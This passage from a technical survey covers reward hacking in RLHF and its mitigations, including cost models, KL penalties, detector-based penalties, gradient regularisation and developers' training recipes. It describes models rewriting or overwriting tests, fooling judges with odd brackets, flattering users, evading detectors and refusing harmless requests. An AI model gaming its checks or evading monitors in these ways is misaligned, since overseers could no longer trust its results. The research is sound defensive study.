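For requirements such as harmlessness, developers have to learn the cost function from people. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach most later work builds on, which trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate *cost model* for harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a model might refuse or give a complete, well-organised answer. A rater who has to pick one overall winner must weigh helpfulness against harm. In Safe RLHF, raters instead say which answer is more helpful and, separately, which is less harmful. They also mark each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm.

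A limit on cost needs a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry formula lacks. Dai, Pan and colleagues use safety labels to set one. They assign a cost of 0 to an imagined answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and train the model to score unsafe answers above 0 and safe ones below.

"Safe RLHF" trains a language model to maximise a reward for helpfulness while limiting a separate cost, a learned measure of harmfulness. The original goal was for every answer to have a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so the method limits the average cost instead, using a multiplier that adjusts the weight on cost during PPO training. Alpaca-7B went through three rounds of this procedure, with new labels collected each time and, from the second round, added prompts from people who had tried to provoke harmful answers. Human evaluators found the final model both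 more helpful and less harmful than the original. The adjustable multiplier also balanced the two goals better than a fixed weight.

### Limits that hold only on average

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still give seriously harmful answers. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 9, the average is 0. The policy can therefore offset a harmful answer by making harmless answers even more cautious. Giving each answer a cost of 0 or 1 prevents this offsetting, because the average is then the rate of harmful answers, but the harmful answers may still cluster on a few prompts.

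Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study training on a fixed set of comparisons from two groups of people, in which the policy maximises one group's reward while guaranteeing the other a minimum average. With a KL penalty, the best policy for each value of the constraint's multiplier has the familiar closed form, so the problem reduces to finding the right multiplier. They bound how far the resulting policy can violate the constraint, given the errors in the estimated rewards, and describe a conservative version with a certificate that the policy meets the minimum. They are explicit that the guarantee covers the average over a known set of prompts. It doesn't cover individual prompts or answers, or new kinds of prompts.

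The guarantee also makes the strong assumption that the true rewards are a linear function of known features. Its margin of error includes a factor of about e²ᴮ for rewards between −B and B, which is about 22,000 when B is 5. Comparisons alone can't show whether a group's reward reaches an absolute minimum, because they don't set a zero point. Latham and Moharrami suggest that a developer can instead require a certain improvement over the reference policy, which stays the same if a constant is added to every score.

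Averaging over *time* causes a different problem, as the three-answer example shows. Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives only exploits if the multiplier is below 8 and only good answers if it is above 8. With a step size of 5, each update adds 4.95 to the multiplier when the policy gives only exploits and subtracts 0.05 when it gives none. The multiplier rises above 8, drifts slowly back below it and rises above it again. About one update in a hundred leaves a policy that always gives the exploit. Exploits make up 1% of answers over the whole run, so the average satisfies the constraint, but no single policy has a rate of 1%.

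*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that in some problems no weighted sum of the rewards produces the desired policy. Its method gives the policy the current multipliers as an extra input and keeps updating them while the policy is in use. This suits a robot that must switch between tasks, but it would be an odd choice for a chatbot, whose designers would not want it to switch between objectives during use.

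With a KL penalty, the best policy changes smoothly with the multiplier, which removes the sudden jump in the example, but real training can still oscillate. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) explain why with a game in which one player changes x to raise the product xy and the other changes y to lower it. If both players take steps of size α at the same time, they circle the solution, x = y = 0, and their distance from it grows by a factor of √(1 + α²) per step. At α = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 139 steps. The policy and multiplier can oscillate in a similar way, and Moskovitz and colleagues show a run in which both the multipliers and the scores swing widely. They note that averaging several runs can hide such swings.

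Developers deploy the last policy of a run, not an average of all of them. Li, Ju and Shroff therefore add a prediction step. Training first estimates how the policy and the multiplier will change, then computes the update from that estimate, which damps the circling. They prove that the last policy converges to the constrained optimum if training can set every answer's probability freely. For a neural network, the proof guarantees only that the last policy ends up near the optimum, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

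Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the adjustable multiplier altogether. They charge a fixed weight, but only for the part of the average cost J_C that exceeds the limit:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \lambda \max\big(J_C(\pi) - d,\; 0\big)$$

In the example, any λ above 8 now gives exactly 1% exploits and 99% good answers. Below the limit, an extra exploit incurs no penalty and gains 8 points over a good answer, while above it the penalty is larger than the gain. An ordinary fixed penalty has no such range of safe weights. Pandit and colleagues prove that if rewards never exceed R in size, a weight of R/ε (or 2R/ε if rewards can be negative) keeps the violation below ε, with no loss of reward compared with the constrained optimum. In practice they use a moderate weight without knowing R, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover their runs. They also acknowledge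 that, despite the method's name, the certificate applies only to the average cost.

### Exploits that satisfy the constraint

All of these methods assume that the cost is measured correctly, but a learned cost model is another proxy with its own errors. Pandit and colleagues examined the cost model from Safe RLHF and found that its scores depend more on alarming words than on meaning. One prompt asked how a character in a novel could pick a lock. The answer "You can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick; call a locksmith or wait" received a cost of 0.80, which counts as unsafe. A refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" was also scored as unsafe, at 0.70.

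Training on comparisons causes part of the problem. When raters compare two harmless answers, the cost model has to give one of them a higher cost. Comparisons also outnumber safety labels, since five answers to one prompt have five labels but form ten pairs. Pandit and colleagues construct a five-answer example in which the model classifies a safe answer as unsafe. They train their own cost model on safety labels alone, and it agrees with human judgments about 92% of the time. But they label any answer with information that could help a malicious user as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, so the model learns a strict definition of harm.

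Mistakes in the other direction, when the cost model misses an exploit, matter more for reward hacking. Suppose that in the three-answer example the exploit comes in two equally common forms and the cost model recognises only one. With a limit of 1% and a KL penalty at β = 1, the multiplier settles at about 4.5. The recognised form then makes up exactly 1% of answers, but the unrecognised form makes up 86%, and the true reward is −4.25. The measured violation is zero, so the problem does not appear in the training records.

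Even a perfect cost model covers only the harms that its designers thought of. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, argues that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still hack the reward. In one experiment, agents moved around a 10 × 10 grid with three traps that carried a high proxy reward but counted against the true objective. An ordinary agent visited traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes. An agent trained with constrained policy optimization (CPO), a method for enforcing limits on cost, visited them 4,301 times. The comparison is weak evidence about constraints that do cover the exploit, because the paper doesn't describe a cost that CPO could have used to avoid the traps. It does support the narrower point that a constraint gives no protection against exploits it doesn't cover.

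Singha proposes to trust rewards less when they are uncertain. Five value estimators score each action, and three simulated annotators rate its reward. With μ for the average estimate, σ_m for the disagreement among the estimators and σ_h for the disagreement among the annotators, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)}$$

(Here λ, α and β are weights that the designer sets, unrelated to the multiplier and the KL coefficient.) This reduced trap visits to 274. In a smaller grid, the ordinary agent made 16 visits. Measuring both kinds of disagreement without discounting the reward reduced this only to 13.5, discounting by the estimators' disagreement alone reduced it to 4, and the full method reduced it to almost zero.

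If two scorers give the exploit 10 and 0, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 7.1. With λ = 1 and α = 0.5, two of the paper's settings, the discounted score is 1.1, below the good answer's 2. The discounted reward therefore passes the fixed-answer test when the scorers disagree, but as with any ensemble, it has no effect when both give the exploit 10. For negative scores, the formula makes an uncertain bad action look better, because dividing −5 by a larger number brings it closer to zero.

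The experiment is also designed to meet the condition for the method's success, because one simulated annotator gives erratic ratings specifically in the traps, so disagreement marks the exploit. The agent's true return in the smaller grid improved from −19.8 to −4.0 but stayed negative. Another table for the 10 × 10 grid lists 141 trap visits for the baseline and 10 for the new method, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures of 4,290 and 274.

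In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) use uncertainty to decide where to apply a KL penalty. They train image generators, which also hack their rewards. One model rewarded for legible text in its pictures learned to produce noisy, unrealistic images with blurred backgrounds. He, Ye and colleagues argue that penalising every sample slows learning unnecessarily, because only samples with a wrong reward cause hacking.

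He, Ye and colleagues compare each image's rank under the proxy reward with its average rank under two other reward models. If an image outranks 95% of its batch under the proxy but only 40% on average under the other two, the gap is 55 percentage points, and the image probably exploits the proxy. They apply the KL penalty only to the images with the largest gaps, and found that penalising about 10% of samples was enough to prevent hacking.

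In the three-answer example, a KL penalty at β = 4 on every answer gives 15% good answers and a true reward of 0.25. If such a gate applied the same penalty only to the exploit, the best policy would give 99.7% good answers and 0.3% exploits, for a true reward of 1.98. The gate still requires a choice of β, since at β = 1 the exploit would take over completely. An image that also fools the other two reward models has a small gap, so it escapes the penalty.

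He and colleagues also replace the reference model from time to time with a recent copy of the policy, so that the penalty doesn't hold back a model that has improved. Each replacement resets the measured distance to zero. If the gate has missed an exploit by then, the exploit becomes part of the new reference policy, and the KL penalty starts to preserve it.

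## Comparisons with methods aimed at the exploit

Beigi and colleagues object to black-box mitigations because they believe the opacity of RLHF makes reward hacking worse. Nobody can see which features of an answer the reward model overrates, or which of these the policy has learned to produce, and limiting the training doesn't reveal either. They add that a KL penalty holds back useful learning, that ensembles take a lot of compute for large models, and that a length penalty misses other exploits, such as rewriting tests.

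Only part of this evidence supports the criticism that black-box mitigations treat symptoms. The resources an ensemble requires don't affect whether it corrects the reward score, and a length penalty is a targeted mitigation. The criticism is strongest against the KL penalty, which leaves the reward score unchanged.

### Finding the features behind a hack

The method in *IR³* repairs a model that has already been through RLHF. It compares answers from before and after that training and works out which reward would explain the change. The closed-form solution for the best policy under a KL penalty, solved for the reward, gives

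$$R(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

In the three-answer example at β = 1, training raises the exploit from 0.1% to 93.1% of answers and makes the good and ordinary answers rarer. The natural logarithm of each answer's probability after training divided by its probability before is 6.84 for the exploit, −1.16 for the good answer and −3.16 for the ordinary one. The gaps between these values are 8 and 2, the same as the gaps between the proxy rewards of 10, 2 and 0.

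In practice, a network estimates this reward from samples. It receives five answers to a prompt, one from the later model and four from the earlier one, and learns to give the later model's answer the highest score. Across five reward models, the reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the original scores. The paper calls the original scores "ground truth", but they are the proxy rewards used in training, so a faithful reconstruction also reproduces their errors.

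To separate the errors from the rest, Beigi and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that describes another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The reward then becomes a sum,

$$R(y) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(y) + c$$

where fᵢ is how strongly feature i is present in the answer and ωᵢ is how much reward each unit of it adds. The next step needs about 100 to 500 answers that someone has labelled as hacked. For each feature, the researchers compare its average contribution on these answers, H̄ᵢ, with its mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ on general data:

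$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The method flags a feature if it adds reward on hacked answers and its Hᵢ exceeds 2. Hᵢ is the increase in the feature's contribution on hacked answers, divided by the standard deviation of its normal contribution. Suppose one feature normally adds 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.7 on hacked answers. Its Hᵢ is 3, so the method flags it. Another feature normally adds 2.0 points, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and adds 2.2 on hacked answers. It contributes more reward, but its Hᵢ is only 0.25, so the method keeps it.

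For a model that wrote overlong answers, the method flagged 22 features in four groups: verbosity, restatement, needless caveats and list-like padding. For a model that refused too many harmless requests, it flagged 19, including refusal templates and hedging phrases.

The simplest repair trains the model further on the reward without the flagged features. A stronger version also subtracts their contribution from what remains. If 9 of the exploit's 10 points came from flagged features, the exploit would score 1 in the simple version and, with the subtraction at full weight, −8 in the stronger one, compared with 2 for the good answer. A third version caps the flagged contribution with a multiplier, and a fourth fine-tunes the model on its own answers that rely least on flagged features.

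Every version of the targeted method that uses reinforcement learning keeps a KL penalty alongside the corrected reward. The penalty measures drift from the model that has already learned to hack, so it protects that model's abilities but also makes the hacking slower to remove.

### The comparison with KL penalties and clipping

The table compares ordinary PPO, several existing defences and the version that subtracts the flagged features. The gold reward, and the gap by which the proxy reward exceeds it, come from an experiment that used a known reward model as the gold judge. The refusal rates come from an experiment on excessive caution.

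| Method | Gold reward | Gap between proxy and gold | Refusals of harmless prompts | Correct refusals of harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.02 | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Reward clipping, c = 4 | 3.72 | 1.48 | 19.5% | 89.2% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Subtracting flagged features | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |

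The KL penalty and clipping both helped, but each closed less than a third as much of the gap as the targeted method did. The KL penalty also reduced both needless and justified refusals, as one would expect of a defence that doesn't distinguish between them. Justified refusals fell by only 1.6 percentage points, though, and the comparison has no error bars.

InfoRM, a reward model trained to limit how much information it keeps about each answer, did better than either. It changes the score without anyone having to identify an exploit. It closed about half as much of the gap as the targeted method did, so part of the targeted method's advantage may come from correcting the reward at all rather than from knowing what to correct.

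The length penalty reduced needless refusals by more than the KL penalty did, even though Beigi and colleagues say that it applies only to verbosity. Refusals in this experiment may have been long, or the differences between the weaker defences may be mostly noise.

The experiment has other limits. It used Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, and tested only one setting for each of the older defences. *ODIN* had found that the results of KL penalties and clipping depend heavily on tuning, so a better β or a lower reward limit might have narrowed the difference. The table omits ensembles, the black-box defence most likely to change which answers score highest. The researchers also gave the targeted method labelled examples of the same kinds of hacking they then tested it on. The size of its lead is therefore uncertain, but tuning the older defences probably wouldn't eliminate a lead this large.

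### Penalising hacks that a detector catches

A more direct approach is to detect hacked answers during training and remove their reward. Khalifa and colleagues tried this in *Countdown-Code*, their puzzle environment with an editable test. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including cheats, which made up about 1.2%. After reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 96% of puzzles, almost always by rewriting the test.

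The penalty gives a reward of 1 for solving a puzzle honestly, 1 − p for a detected hack and 0 for a failure, with p set to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. Every value kept the hacking rate below 20%, and larger values worked better. The rate of honest solutions recovered and kept rising.

Adding instructions against cheating to every prompt suppressed hacking faster but damaged the model's honest work. The model ended up solving no puzzles under the stricter wording and about 40% under the milder one. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning gave the best result, about 78%. This requires reliably checking every example, but only once, before reinforcement learning begins.

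When the reward is 0 or 1, a KL penalty alone preserves the ratio of hacks to correct answers. Subtracting a penalty p from the reward for every hack multiplies that ratio by exp(−p/β) in the optimal policy, where β is the KL coefficient, so even a small penalty changes it. With p = 0.25 and β = 0.1, hacks become about 12 times rarer relative to correct answers.

This describes the optimum, but GRPO can behave differently on hard puzzles, because a penalty of this size discourages cheating only where the model sometimes finds an honest solution. Suppose p is 0.75 and a group of eight answers contains one hack and seven failures. The hack earns 0.25, which is above the average reward of 0.03, so the update makes it more likely. If the group instead contains one hack, four correct answers and three failures, the average is 0.53 and the update makes the hack less likely.

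The penalty also reduced cheating on tasks outside the training environment. On HumanEval, a public coding benchmark, the unpenalised model cheated in 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. Stronger penalties lowered this to 15%. The cheating there took other forms, such as hard-coding the expected outputs, so penalising one exploit partly reduced others.

### What happens when the detector makes mistakes

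In *Countdown-Code*, a program can find every hack by checking whether the model edited the protected parts of the files. Most detectors are less reliable. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, measured the effect of detector errors. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems, where it could earn full reward by overwriting the function that runs the tests. Before this training, the model tried this 0.09% of the time. It discovered the exploit after about 80 to 100 training steps, and in the final evaluation it hacked 79% of the time.

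With a perfect detector, a penalty held the hacking rate at about 0%, and the model wrote correct code at least as often as one trained without the loophole. *Screening*, which discards detected hacks from the update instead of penalising them, resulted in a hacking rate of 0.9%. Discarding successful hacks doesn't discourage related behaviour, and attempts to overwrite the test function became more common even when the code was correct.

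The researchers then flipped some of the detector's verdicts at random. At 90% accuracy, the penalty led to an average hacking rate of 15%, because one of three runs learned the exploit. A simple calculation shows why errors of this kind leave an incentive to cheat. The penalty equalled the reward for correct code, so the average rewards for the three outcomes (ignoring a small bonus for formatting) are:

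| Detector accuracy | Correct code | Hack | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

Correct code always earns the most. But on a problem the model can't solve, a hack now earns more than an honest failure, and the gap grows as the detector gets worse.

A detector's accuracy alone doesn't predict how well penalties based on it prevent hacking. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was only 80% accurate during training, yet penalties based on it kept the hacking rate at 0%. A language-model judge was right only about half the time but caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks, and penalties based on it also gave some protection. The model learns to cheat from missed hacks, while false alarms mainly harm its coding. These comparisons are rough because each method had only three runs.

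*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) extends the work to medical conversations in which the reward partly favours flattery. Models trained with the best interventions matched those trained without a loophole and showed no significant increase in hacking, but results varied between runs.

A detector also becomes part of the reward, so the policy can learn to exploit the detector. Wong, Engels and Nanda found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) that models can evade even highly accurate detectors by exploiting their systematic flaws. Detectors suppressed hacking better when they gave the model more information about what they penalised, but models also evaded these detectors more often. Adding easier problems could also reduce hacking. This fits the calculation above, because the model can earn more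 reward by answering honestly on an easy problem.

The team also designed better detectors for medical chat and biography writing. The ICML abstract reports that these cut hacking from 70–100% to 0%. Another version of the abstract reports only that some of the interventions reduced hacking to its level before training.

### Steering training towards flat regions

A third approach, besides limiting all learning and finding the exploit, is to guess what exploits have in common. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose that exploits tend to lie on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. For example, if a judge gives a wrong answer top marks because of some odd brackets, removing the brackets should make the score drop sharply.

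Their method subtracts the squared length of the gradient of the average proxy reward J:

$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \gamma\,\|\nabla J\|^2$$

The gradient describes how quickly the average reward changes as the model's weights change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The argument for it has three steps:

1. Penalising large gradients steers training towards flat maxima, where a small change in the weights hardly changes the average reward.
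2. At a flat maximum, two similar answers from the policy rarely receive very different proxy rewards.
3. If the true reward changes gradually between similar answers, a large jump in the proxy reward between them must be an error. Fewer jumps therefore mean fewer errors of this kind.

The third step has a precise form. Suppose that the true rewards of two similar answers differ by at most a, and that with probability P a pair of similar answers has proxy rewards more than K apart. The reward model's loss on the policy's answers then exceeds the loss of a perfect scorer by at least

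$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(a)\big)^2\, P$$

With K = 4, a = 0.5 and P = 0.1, this lower limit on the error is about 0.026. Because it is only a lower limit, reducing P removes one source of error but does not guarantee an accurate score. The proof also assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, while a language model's actions are discrete tokens.

The experimental results are stronger than the proof. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on three kinds of reward. They measured chat performance by win rate against reference answers, and mathematics performance by the percentage of school problems answered correctly.

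| Task and model size | Starting model | No defence | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Chat, 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Chat, 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics with a judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Mathematics with a judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Mathematics with a rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
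| Mathematics with a rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The mathematics results with a judge are the most convincing, because the problems have known answers. Without a defence, the policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient grew as the hacking began. The chat results are weaker evidence, since GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the final answers. But the researchers searched for the best strength of each penalty in the chat runs and stopped the runs early, so the comparison was fairer to the KL penalty than the one in *IR³*.

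The gradient penalty also adds little computing time. In one setup, it lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds per step.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour regions where the proxy reward is flat but wrong. They didn't observe this and know of no proxy reward with such regions, but instruction checkers seem to have them. The answer "No. 0 1 2 3 4" would still earn full marks if almost any of its wording changed. The whole ensemble's shared preference for longer summaries may be similar, because it raised the scores of a broad range of answers.

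Gradient regularisation needs access to the model's weights, but it is black-box in the sense relevant to this dispute because it can be used without knowing which feature the policy is exploiting. It relies on an assumption about exploits in general and can fail when that assumption is false.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (2026) applies the KL penalty only to the model's predictions of the words in the prompt, not to its answers. Hacking stayed below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training led to rates of up to 100%, and accuracy was as good or better. The reward didn't change, so an ideal policy could keep its predictions about the prompt and still use the exploit. The protection must therefore come from the way the same weights handle both prompt and answer.

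### Steering the finished model

Developers can also act on an exploit after training. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, tested Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks with deliberately wrong tests, which only a hack could pass. The model hacked 27% of the time. The researchers used a small set of labelled transcripts to find a direction associated with hacking in the model's internal activity, then shifted the activity away from that direction while the model worked.

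The best version of the intervention reduced hacking to 0%, while the share of ordinary tasks that the model solved rose from 75% to 82%. A written set of principles in the prompt did almost as well, with 2% hacking, though the researchers expect instructions to lose their effect in very long sessions. The study covers one model and relies on a language model's labels. Although the intervention targets the exploit, it doesn't change the reward or the trained weights, so it acts on the behaviour and not on its cause.

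### Exploits that nobody has found

The best reply to the charge is that a targeted method depends on its designers knowing what to target. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that collecting their labelled examples requires some idea of what hacking looks like, which limits the method's use against unexpected hacks. Their repair also begins only after a full training run has produced the flawed model, whereas a KL penalty works from the first step and needs no examples.

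The experiments in *IR³*, *Countdown-Code* and *Steering RL Training* don't measure this advantage, because the researchers in each case knew the exploit when they set up the targeted defence. A fairer comparison would include one exploit that the developer knows and another that the developer doesn't, and measure both.

A black-box mitigation can act on unknown exploits, but it may not. A KL penalty preserves a hack that the reference policy already uses. Clipping misses an exploit that scores below the limit, and an ensemble misses an error that all its members share.

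Knowing the exploit does not ensure that a defence addresses its cause. Screening removed every successful hack from the updates, yet attempts to hack still increased. In *Countdown-Code*, the cause is that the model can edit its own test. Khalifa and colleagues recommend making the verifier read-only, which closes that route without any penalty, but someone must first notice that the file can be edited.

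### The charge against each defence

The criticism largely holds for the KL penalty, which fails the fixed-answer test and didn't raise the gold score at a given KL divergence in the OpenAI experiments. The penalty did help in *IR³*, but stopping the run earlier might have helped as much. The newer results don't change this conclusion for the standard penalty, but they show that a defence can fail the fixed-answer test and still work by changing the path that training takes. Gradient regularisation doesn't change the scores either, yet it led to better policies than a tuned KL penalty.

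Reward clipping changes the scores and can shrink the exploit's advantage over a good answer, but at best the two score the same. *IR³* shows a modest benefit from one setting, a limit of 4. Judging clipping properly would require a plot of true reward against KL divergence with and without it, but the main clipping studies plot their results against answer length or the amount of training.

An ensemble can counter an exploit when its members disagree about it, and Eisenstein and colleagues measured better scores with ensembles than with a single reward model at the same KL divergence. When the members share an error, a targeted method such as the two-headed reward model in *ODIN* can still correct the score if someone has noticed the problem.

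## What developers report about training deployed models

Several developers who publish their training recipes no longer use a KL penalty when they train models to reason. Most of the detail comes from companies and institutes that release their models' weights.

### Who has dropped the KL penalty, and why

Xiaomi removed the penalty in *MiMo* (2025), and the Allen Institute for AI did so in *Olmo 3* (2025). The team behind the GLM models left it out in *GLM-4.5* (2025) and again in *GLM-5* (2026). *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which covers a smaller project on science and mathematics problems, made the same choice. All of them use variants of GRPO, but their reasons differ:

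| Recipe | Stated reason for training without a KL penalty |
|---|---|
| *MiMo* | It "unleashes the full potential of the policy model" and training stays stable |
| *GLM-4.5* | None |
| *Olmo 3* | The policy can change more freely, and removal "does not lead to over-optimization or destabilized training" |
| *GLM-5* | "to accelerate RL improvement" |
| *Aryabhata 2* | The policy and the reference model didn't both fit in the memory of two H100 GPUs |

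Only the Olmo team mentions overoptimisation in its reason for dropping the penalty. It cites other projects that did the same, but reports no comparison run. Lambert shows the public log of a run on an earlier model, OLMo-2-7B, which trained with β = 0 for about a million episodes. The reward climbs, while the KL divergence rises and then fluctuates, and Lambert calls this a healthy shape. But the curves could look the same if some of the reward came from hacks, because neither measures the true reward.

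According to Lambert, the Kimi recipes also have no KL penalty and no reference policy, up to and including the 2.8-trillion-parameter model in *Kimi K3* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the GRPO settings in the reinforcement learning stage stay close to those of earlier work, but gives no KL coefficient.

Settings in public code aren't a reliable guide to what developers do. The open-instruct code sets the KL coefficient β to 0.05, but the Olmo team used open-instruct to train Olmo 3 without a KL penalty. "No KL penalty" may also apply to only one stage of training. The team trained Olmo 3 with DPO before reinforcement learning, and DPO's loss is derived from an objective with a KL penalty.

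### Why automatic checks are different

A learned reward model gets less reliable as the policy drifts, which is one reason for the KL penalty. A program that compares the final answer with a known one doesn't have this problem, because it accepts 12 as the answer to 3 × 4 however unusual the reasoning.

The errors of an automatic check don't depend on how far the model has moved from its starting point either. If the model can overwrite the test file, it can do so from the first training step. Training can make the model use that loophole far more often, as it did in *Steering RL Training*.

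When the reward is 0 or 1, a small KL penalty barely limits either learning or reward hacking at the optimum. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.05, the closed-form solution multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by exp(20), or about 485 million. If the reference policy gives an accepted answer one time in a million, the optimal policy gives one 99.8% of the time. This is true whether the accepted answers are real solutions or, on a problem the reference policy never solves, hacks of the check.

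The faster improvement the GLM team wanted must therefore come mostly from the path training takes, where the KL penalty also discourages changes unrelated to the reward. Lambert concludes that checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models, so the KL penalty matters less. That is reasonable when the check has few loopholes, but a check with an easily exploited loophole can lead to severe hacking.

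Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as projects that dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, and warn that doing the same with reward models or judges risks reward hacking. But Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also used a judge model. About 21,000 of its 105,000 prompts were general chat, and Qwen3 32B scored those answers from 0 to 1, in some cases without a reference answer. In *GLM-5*, the reasoning stage also used judge models for some tasks. Both teams have therefore dropped the penalty in settings where the scorer can become less accurate as the policy drifts.

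Some of these recipes have also loosened the limit on each update that GRPO borrows from PPO. The GLM team lets a probability grow by a factor of 1.28 instead of the usual 1.2, and the Olmo team also raised the upper limit to allow larger updates. If an exploit's share of answers grew by the full factor with every batch, it would go from 0.1% to 85% in 28 batches at 1.28, compared with 37 at 1.2. *ODIN* found less hacking with a tighter limit, although its scorer was a learned reward model.

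### Limits aimed at a different kind of drift

Models that use tools work through long sequences of steps, which has created a different stability problem. Lambert reports that developers are adding limits again, this time on how far the policy in training drifts from the policy that produced the samples, rather than from the reference policy.

Developers generate answers with fast inference software and compute updates with separate training software. Even with the same weights, small numerical differences between the two give the same token slightly different probabilities. In *GLM-5*, the update includes a token only if the ratio of its training probability to its inference probability lies between 1/β and β, with β = 2. A token with a probability of 0.30 in the inference software and 0.12 in the training software has a ratio of 0.4, so the update excludes it. This β is not a KL coefficient,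 although it has the same symbol.

Like PPO's clipping, this limit compares the policy with a very recent version of itself, so it can't stop slow movement towards an exploit. Developers who report a limit for stability may therefore not be using a KL penalty in the sense used here.

Training can also collapse for reasons unrelated to the reward. The GLM team found that performance dropped sharply after a few training steps when they used some fast but non-deterministic versions of the operation that selects which earlier tokens the model attends to. Switching to a slower, deterministic version solved the problem. Someone looking only at answer quality could mistake such a drop for reward hacking.

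*TMax*, a 2026 recipe by Ivison and colleagues for models that work in a computer terminal, provides the clearest measurement of the KL penalty's drawbacks in this setting. Lambert, one of its authors, says that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0. Instabilities didn't appear in tasks with fewer than five turns and increased in tasks with more than ten.

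A policy trained without a penalty can still stay close to the original. Lambert cites *RL's Razor* (2026), in which Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions near the original policy because it learns from the policy's own answers. This helps the model retain older skills, but the closest solution that earns the reward may still be a hack. For a model that can already edit files, overwriting a test may be a smaller change than learning to solve a hard programming problem.

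### Bounded scores and mixed scorers

Reward clipping would add little to these recipes, because most of their scores can't exceed 1. In *Olmo 3*, the mathematics check returns 0 or 1, the instruction check returns 1 only if the answer meets every constraint, and the judge gives at most 1. On the mathematics and instruction tasks, an exploit can therefore score no higher than a correct answer. On the judged tasks, an exploit might score 1.0 where a good answer scores 0.8.

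How developers combine the parts of a reward can matter more than its maximum value. Rule-based rewards often add a point for the correct answer to a point for the required format, so a well-formatted wrong answer gets half the maximum. *Aryabhata 2* multiplies the two parts instead, so the same answer gets nothing. This removes the incentive to perfect the format alone, but someone had to anticipate that exploit.

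*GLM-5* describes the closest thing to an ensemble, a mixture of scorers for general training. It combines fixed rules, reward models that output a score directly, and judge models that write an evaluation. The GLM team considers the direct reward models efficient but more open to hacking, and the judges more robust but noisier. These scorers should share fewer errors than five reward models trained on the same comparisons, because a fixed rule can't pick up the raters' biases. But each rule covers only part of an answer's quality, so only the learned scorers can penalize an answer that is vague but breaks no rule.

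*GLM-4.5* describes instruction-following training that scored answers with a mixture of rules, a reward model and a critique model, on prompts covering 151 types of constraint. Scores on a separate instruction-following benchmark rose along with the reward, and the GLM team saw no clear evidence of reward hacking in about 1,000 steps. They credit the mixture, but the published curve includes no run with a single scorer for comparison. The benchmark also may not detect the loss of answer quality that Yoon and colleagues found.

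To reduce rare faults, the same team built a separate set of prompts and trained on it at the end. Mixed languages, excessive repetition and formatting mistakes often appeared in less than 1% of outputs, so penalising them during general training was inefficient. In groups of 16 answers, a fault that occurs in 1% of answers appears in only about one group in seven.

### DeepSeek's judge and its teachers

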